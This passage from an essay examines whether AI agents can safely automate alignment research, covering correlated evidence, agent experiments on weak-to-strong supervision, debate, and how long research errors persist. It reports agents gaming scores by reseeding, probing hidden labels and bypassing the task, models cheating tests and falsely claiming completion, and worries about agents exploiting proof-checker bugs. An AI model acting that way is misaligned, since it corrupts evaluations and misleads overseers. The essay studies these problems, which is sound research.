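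If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. Bowkis and colleagues set aside the danger that an agent might sabotage the research, and argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if every agent is trying to help.

People make mistakes in hard-to-supervise work too, but Bowkis and colleagues give four reasons why agents' mistakes may be harder to catch:

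1. Developers train agents on human approval. This removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
2. Agents make mistakes that people would not expect. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it.
3. Solutions for very advanced AI may depend on arguments that no human can follow.
4. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers.

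They add that agents will produce research faster than people can review it carefully.

The argument is a forecast, and its evidence from current models is limited. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. These figures cover only behavior that someone noticed, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The figures do not measure whether reviewers miss more errors in agents' research than in people's.

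Combining evidence from several papers can mislead even if nobody made a mistake in any particular paper. Suppose an agent writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next model is not scheming. If all ten assume the same theory of how models behave, an error in that theory could make them all wrong.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Start with a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and let each paper's result be twice as likely if it is not. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is still a 20% chance, after seeing all the results, that the shared theory is false and the papers therefore tell us nothing. The probability of scheming is then

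0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10,

or about a hundred times higher. Ten more papers based on the same theory would hardly change this figure, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the theory.

A reader can allow for a shared theory if the papers state it. Other connections are harder to see, such as a habit that every copy of an agent learned in training. Bowkis and colleagues note that papers can be dependent as a group even when no two of them are. An assessment could rely on a few key papers for simplicity, but its conclusion would then depend on who chose them. Safety engineers already use Bayesian belief networks to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, which would help with known dependencies.

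### An experiment with an answer key

Researchers at Anthropic have tested how well agents do on alignment problems whose solutions can be scored. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model has to teach a stronger one. The problem represents a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

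In the main task, a model had to predict which of two chat answers people would prefer. The teacher, with half a billion parameters, labelled the training examples and got some of them wrong. The student, with four billion parameters, had to learn from this flawed teacher. The score is the performance gap recovered,

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy),

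where the ceiling is the accuracy of the same student when it trains on the correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 75%, PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that is no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

All three accuracies require correct labels for the test examples, and the ceiling also requires correct labels for training. Wen and colleagues had these labels but kept them from the agents and the student. The agents submitted predictions to a separate server, which returned only a score. People supervising an AI system that knew more than they did would have no such labels. They could try the agents' methods but could not calculate PGR to see whether the methods had worked.

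Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. With the accuracies in the example above, a student would score 64.6% at a PGR of 0.23 and 79.4% at 0.97.

The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they could invent new methods and submit as many predictions as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become a validation set, which is data researchers use to choose between methods. Scores on such data tend to be too high.

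Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, judging whether solutions to maths and programming problems were correct. The best method worked on both. The other worked on maths but failed on programming, because it depended on what the student could already do without training. They also tried a highly ranked method (PGR 0.78) on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they had not drawn enough information out of the larger model, and that the method may still be sound.

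### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Some trained models with many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score highest. Others worked out hidden labels by changing their answer to only one test example at a time and seeing which version scored higher. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

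On the maths task, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one. On the programming task, they tested the programs by running them, which made both the teacher and the student unnecessary. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others.

The task had an exact score, but these tricks still support Bowkis and colleagues' warning about unexpected mistakes. Wen and colleagues did discover the tricks, however, and they had a clear rule for what counted as cheating, because a method that ignores the teacher is not weak-to-strong supervision. The tricks also worked on harder examples from the same task, so testing on those examples did not expose them. The researchers recommend trying each method on entirely new datasets.

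### Ten alignment failures

In the August 2026 follow-up, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten alignment failures, such as deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* describes how five agents at a time, based on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train a failure out of a small open model. The agents could see their scores on three to five public benchmarks but not the test examples. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

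closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so that a method could not make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing well on another. Scores of 0.4 and 0.1 give √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2, while 0.8 and 0 give 0.

For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the failures in almost all of the open-ended conversations that Petri, the automated auditor, held with the models. When the agents could optimise only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over.

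Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas covering seven of the failures from 28 researchers with AI safety experience. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' best method was the highest-scoring of roughly 150.

The agents cheated less than the earlier study might suggest. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, and 26 of those involved rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance. Chen and colleagues did not select any of the 39 as their final method for a failure. They caution that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

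The improvements may have come with worse instruction following. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the check could not detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

In another experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% for alignment in Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Chen and colleagues rejected any training data that made the model more likely to recognise a test, which partly addresses AISI's worry about newer models. But the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so this result is weaker evidence than the tests on hidden benchmarks.

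The follow-up also contains the kind of correlated evidence that concerns Bowkis and colleagues. Claude models devised the methods, approved the code and looked for cheating, and another Claude model ran and judged the Petri audits of the open models. If Claude models tend to miss the same kind of deception, several of these checks could fail together. The public benchmarks scored by fixed rules do not have this weakness.

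### How far does hard-to-check work limit the plan?

The argument by Bowkis and colleagues is about tasks without a score, so the experiments do not refute it. Chen and colleagues cite it as a reason for choosing measurable failures. The disagreement is about how much of alignment research can be turned into problems with a score, and whether solving those problems helps with the rest.

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic and a co-author of the weak-to-strong study, is among the more optimistic about checking alignment research. He has long argued that it is easier than producing the research. The study fits that view, since he and his colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. They conclude that the main bottleneck is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. They also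 hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let researchers train models for tasks that nobody can score. But they expect methods to become harder to verify if researchers reward agents only for results.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical research, where experiments give feedback, from conceptual research, where people may have only their own judgement of an argument to rely on. He expects conceptual research to be harder to automate safely, but does not think this makes automating alignment research hopeless. AI agents could do the empirical work first, including research on how training on checkable tasks affects performance on uncheckable ones, and the results could help people decide when to trust agents with the conceptual work.

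Bowkis and colleagues agree that such research is needed, but they object that nobody can confirm an ability has carried over to a task without some way of judging performance on that task. One of the agents' methods did well on chat preferences but failed on programming, and Wen and colleagues learned this only because they had correct labels for programming too. There would be no second set of labels for a claim about a model's motives. Carlsmith's order of work therefore seems sensible, but the last step would still be needed, though it would be easier.

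### Could a debate replace the answer key?

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed structured debate as one way to judge claims that can't be checked against known answers. Two AI systems could argue opposite sides of a question while a person judges. Each side tries to find the weakest step in the other's argument, and the judge rules only on that step. If an argument has 1,000 steps and the debaters halve the disputed part each round, they reach a single step after about ten rounds. In a deductive argument with a false conclusion, at least one premise or inference must be wrong, so an honest debater always has an error to point to.

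The claim that Mythos 5 attacked because it believed its target was simulated can be partly checked. A critic could check the transcript to see whether the model's reasoning mentioned a simulation before the attack or only afterwards. The critic could then predict that the model would attack just as often if told that the target was real, which is what AISI found. The defender could reply that the model did not believe what it was told. The judge could not check that reply against any record and would have to decide how plausible it is.

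A debate of this kind would still be useful, because it would replace a vague claim about motive with several specific ones, some of which an experiment could refute, and show that the remaining disagreement is about what the model believed. The judge might still be unable to resolve that disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about safety assessments, where a judge might have to decide how far the results of an experiment on a model with a planted behaviour apply to the next model. They think breaking a question down helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and consider it an open question how often this is true in alignment research.

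Correlated evidence is a more serious difficulty. In the example with ten papers, each paper may be right within its stated uncertainty, so a critic who examines them one at a time will not find the mistake, which is treating them as independent. A critic could attack the theory behind them, but only after noticing that the papers share it, and two debaters with the same weights might both overlook it. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing forms of debate cannot handle such assessments. Irving, who co-wrote the paper, was also one of the people who first proposed debate.

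One proposal is to test new forms of debate on questions that are hard for the judge but not for everyone. Non-experts would judge questions that specialists can answer reliably, or agents would debate the outcome of research projects that finished after their training data ended. Researchers could then compare how often judges reach the right answer with and without debate. They could test debates about explanations of networks in the same way, using models whose circuits or planted behaviours are known. If debate did not help in these tests, it would be hard to justify relying on it to judge a model's motives.

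## How much longer do errors last without ground truth?

In the best-documented cases, critics refuted wrong claims about robustness within a year, but doubtful claims about explanations went unchallenged for one to four years. There are few such cases, and nobody seems to have measured the difference systematically.

### What have researchers measured?

In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) discuss how errors in machine learning research are corrected. They say that peer-reviewed evidence on critiques of published papers is scarce, and they rely partly on anecdotes and their own experience. No study appears to compare the time from claim to refutation across areas of machine learning.

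*The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) found arithmetic or statistical errors in 22 of the 49 papers in its convenience sample, but it did not measure how long those errors lasted.

*The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) measures how long errors last at a later stage, once the papers containing them have been retracted. It followed 762 Wikipedia citations of retracted papers, and editors had corrected 484 of them by the end of the study. The median time to correction was 1,344 days, or about 3.7 years. It was 228 days in the physical sciences and 2,720 days in the life sciences, about twelve times as long. All of the papers had been officially retracted, so the speed of correction can differ widely between fields even when the error is equally clear.

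That study also had to allow for the 278 citations that nobody had corrected yet. It used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which gives the share still uncorrected after time t as

S(t) = Π over correction times tᵢ ≤ t of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ),

where dᵢ is the number corrected at time tᵢ and nᵢ is the number still uncorrected and under observation just before. Leaving out the uncorrected cases would make correction look faster than it is.

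The same bias affects any comparison of refuted claims. Suppose two fields each publish ten wrong claims. In the first, critics refute all ten after a year. In the second, they refute two after a year and never notice the other eight. The average time to refutation is one year in both fields. Correcting for this bias would require knowing how many unrefuted claims are wrong, which nobody knows in a field without ground truth.

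### Claims and challenges by date

Without such a study, the best available evidence comes from cases with known dates. Springenberg and colleagues introduced Guided Backpropagation in December 2014, and Selvaraju and colleagues introduced Guided GradCAM in October 2016. Both methods failed the randomisation test that Adebayo and colleagues published in October 2018.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was one of the first papers to apply SAEs to language models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) states the first of two challenges in its title. Korznikov and colleagues raised the second when their partly random SAEs scored nearly as well as trained ones.

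| Claim | Date of claim | Test or challenge | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct | 20 November 2026 | Certified on 21 November 2026 | 1 day |
| Nine methods for resisting or detecting attacks on image classifiers work | Accepted for ICLR 2018 | Attacks broke six completely and one partly in 2018 | Less than a year |
| Circuit-discovery methods have no clear ranking | April 2023 | Known circuits separated two of them in July 2024 | 15 months |
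| SAEs find interpretable features in language models | September 2023 | Random networks in January 2025, partly random SAEs in February 2026 | 16 and 29 months |
| Guided GradCAM explains image classifiers | October 2016 | Randomisation test in October 2018 | 2 years |
| Guided Backpropagation explains image classifiers | December 2014 | Randomisation test in October 2018 | Nearly 4 years |

The order of the rows is what we would expect if errors last less time when there is ground truth. But the rows describe different kinds of events. The Riemann hypothesis row describes a confirmation, and the circuit discovery row describes an open question that researchers partly settled.

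### A proof certified in a day

Mathematics with a proof checker is the extreme case. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

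Computers could check the proof within a day, faster than any person could have read it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 files had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of release. A second, independently written checker had accepted the whole proof less than two and a half hours later.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) The certificate rests on four findings:

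1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that formal statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

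Proof checkers are programs and can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), the developer of one checker recalls that powerful AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unasked, but built a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. That checker was one of those used on the Riemann hypothesis.

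A wrong proof written in Lean should therefore last only as long as it takes someone to run the checkers. Mathematics has equally exact standards for ordinary proofs, but finding a mistake in one takes a careful reader. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map stood from 1879 until Percy Heawood found the mistake in 1890.

### What the checker leaves to people

A proof checker establishes that a proof proves its formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intend. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena blog, 2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A careless version in Lean uses "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.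 Nobody could prove it, so the mistake would soon be noticed. If a careless statement happened to be true and easy to prove, the checker would accept the proof without warning.

A similar problem arose with the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean version now says that for every complex number s,

if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Loeffler and Stoll (2025) recall in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* that the first version of the Riemann hypothesis they announced lacked the condition s ≠ 1. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, two other mathematicians pointed out the omission. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the library assigns one. If that value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal hypothesis would have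 been false for a trivial reason. The assigned value turned out to be about −0.977, so the missing condition made no difference.

An expert can easily read a one-line statement, but other statements are much longer. The Xena blog describes a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the crucial ones carefully. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

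The proof was also certified before it was understood. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft that explains the proof in ordinary mathematical language. It is dated the day after the certificate and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

A circuit's faithfulness score doesn't settle whether the circuit does what its description says, so people still have to judge that. Experts could settle the similar question for the Riemann hypothesis by reading one line.

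### Errors that lasted despite a clear measure

Some errors survive for years although anyone could check them. Schaeffer and colleagues give an example from research on training language models. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and a reward model picks the best. In 2020, an OpenAI paper gave a formula for how far this moves the model's answers from their original distribution,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

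Later papers used the formula to study what happens when a model is optimised too hard against a reward model. But other researchers showed in 2024 that it gives only an upper bound on the distance. For example, if a model always writes the same answer, picking the best of four changes nothing, so the true distance is 0, but the formula gives log 4 − 3/4, or about 0.64. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no attempt to find out how the correct calculation would change the earlier results.

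Deep reinforcement learning, in which networks learn by trial and error to play games or control robots, also has exact scores. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues re-examined more than 16 prominent papers and concluded that many of the reported improvements were not real. Some of the papers were six years old, which is longer than Guided Backpropagation went without a serious test.

A third case is Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for representing documents as lists of numbers. Its paper has nearly 14,000 citations, but one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. The evidence was scattered in comments across the internet until Raff and Farris collected it in 2023.

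In robustness research, individual errors were short-lived, but the same kind of error kept returning. Athalye and colleagues cite work from 2017 that identified useless gradients as an incomplete defence, yet seven of the nine methods accepted in 2018 relied on them. A defence published two years later showed one of the warning signs of the same problem.

Something similar happened in interpretability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists work from 2018 and 2019 in which probes recovered information from randomised embeddings. So the idea of testing a method on a random network was well known when the first SAE papers on language models appeared in 2023, but more than a year passed before anyone published that test for SAEs. The compute required was manageable, since each SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

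### Quick challenges without an answer key

Some explanations were challenged quickly. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that small changes to images fool classifiers because the classifiers rely on real patterns in the data that people cannot see. The same year, Nakkiran published a critique, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. As its title suggests, the critique limited the original claim more than it refuted it. Schaeffer and colleagues note that it has only 2% as many citations as the paper it criticises, so a quick reply may do little to change what people believe.

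A 2018 paper in *Nature* claimed that networks trained to keep track of their position naturally develop representations like those in mammals' brains. In 2022, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the original researchers had built these representations into the networks in subtle ways, and that the task had not produced them. Like the previous case, this one concerns why networks do what they do, and there was no ground truth to check the explanation against, but the challenge came after four years instead of within months.

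### What else could explain the gap?

The cases in the table are hand-picked, mostly because they are famous. A claim becomes famous as an error only after someone refutes it, and spectacular refutations are more likely where a measure can fall from 50% to 0%. A fair study would choose claims at random before anyone knew whether they would be refuted, and follow them all for the same length of time.

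It is also hard to say when some claims were refuted. The date is clear for thermometer encoding, because the new attack contradicted the designers' own figure, but it is unclear for Guided Backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* concluded in 2021 that the randomisation method gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient over Guided Backpropagation, and added that nobody knows what the correct maps are. One could date the refutation to 2018 or say it never happened. The SAE results are similar, since Korznikov and colleagues criticised the evidence for SAEs without rejecting SAEs themselves. For these claims, the table gives the time to the first serious challenge, and the time to a settled answer is longer or still unknown.

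Differences between the fields could account for much of the gap:

- **Age.** Researchers had been studying attacks on image classifiers since 2013, and in 2017 Carlini and Wagner had broken ten methods for detecting them. By 2018, critics knew what to look for. Research on SAEs for language models had no such history in 2023.
- **Openness.** Only four of the nine methods from 2018 had complete public code when Athalye and colleagues wrote their paper. They built and released their own versions, which took extra work but did not stop them. An outsider cannot do this for a claim about the internals of a private model.
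- **Incentives.** Breaking a defence was a recognised contribution that a leading conference would publish. Elsewhere critics may see little reward. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a new training method had beaten only a badly tuned competitor. He reported this on Twitter and never wrote a paper, because he thought the research community would not value one.
- **Number of critics.** Carlini took part in the 2018 attacks and also in the 2022 reply to a prize-winning paper on privacy, which appeared in the same year as the paper itself. Two of the fastest refutations therefore depended partly on one person.

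The comparison of circuit-discovery methods avoids some of these problems because the field stayed the same. Conmy and colleagues left the ranking of methods unclear in 2023, and Gupta and colleagues partly clarified it in 2024 using known circuits. Garriga-Alonso worked on both papers, so a change of people or incentives is unlikely to explain the clearer ranking.

This is the best evidence in the table that ground truth itself made the difference, but it is a single case. The second study also used more models, which would have helped even without better ground truth.

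### Fast refutation and slow progress

Researchers quickly refuted wrong claims about robustness to small changes in an image, but they have not solved the problem. Even the leading CIFAR-10 model fails on more than a quarter of the test images under attack.

The refutations did help researchers decide what to work on. Adversarial training survived them, and later work, mostly on improving it, has raised the best score by almost 30 points. Researchers can measure that gain because they tested the old and new models in the same way. They can't compare the explanations of 2018 and 2024 like this, so it is harder to tell whether interpretability has advanced more slowly or its progress is only harder to measure.
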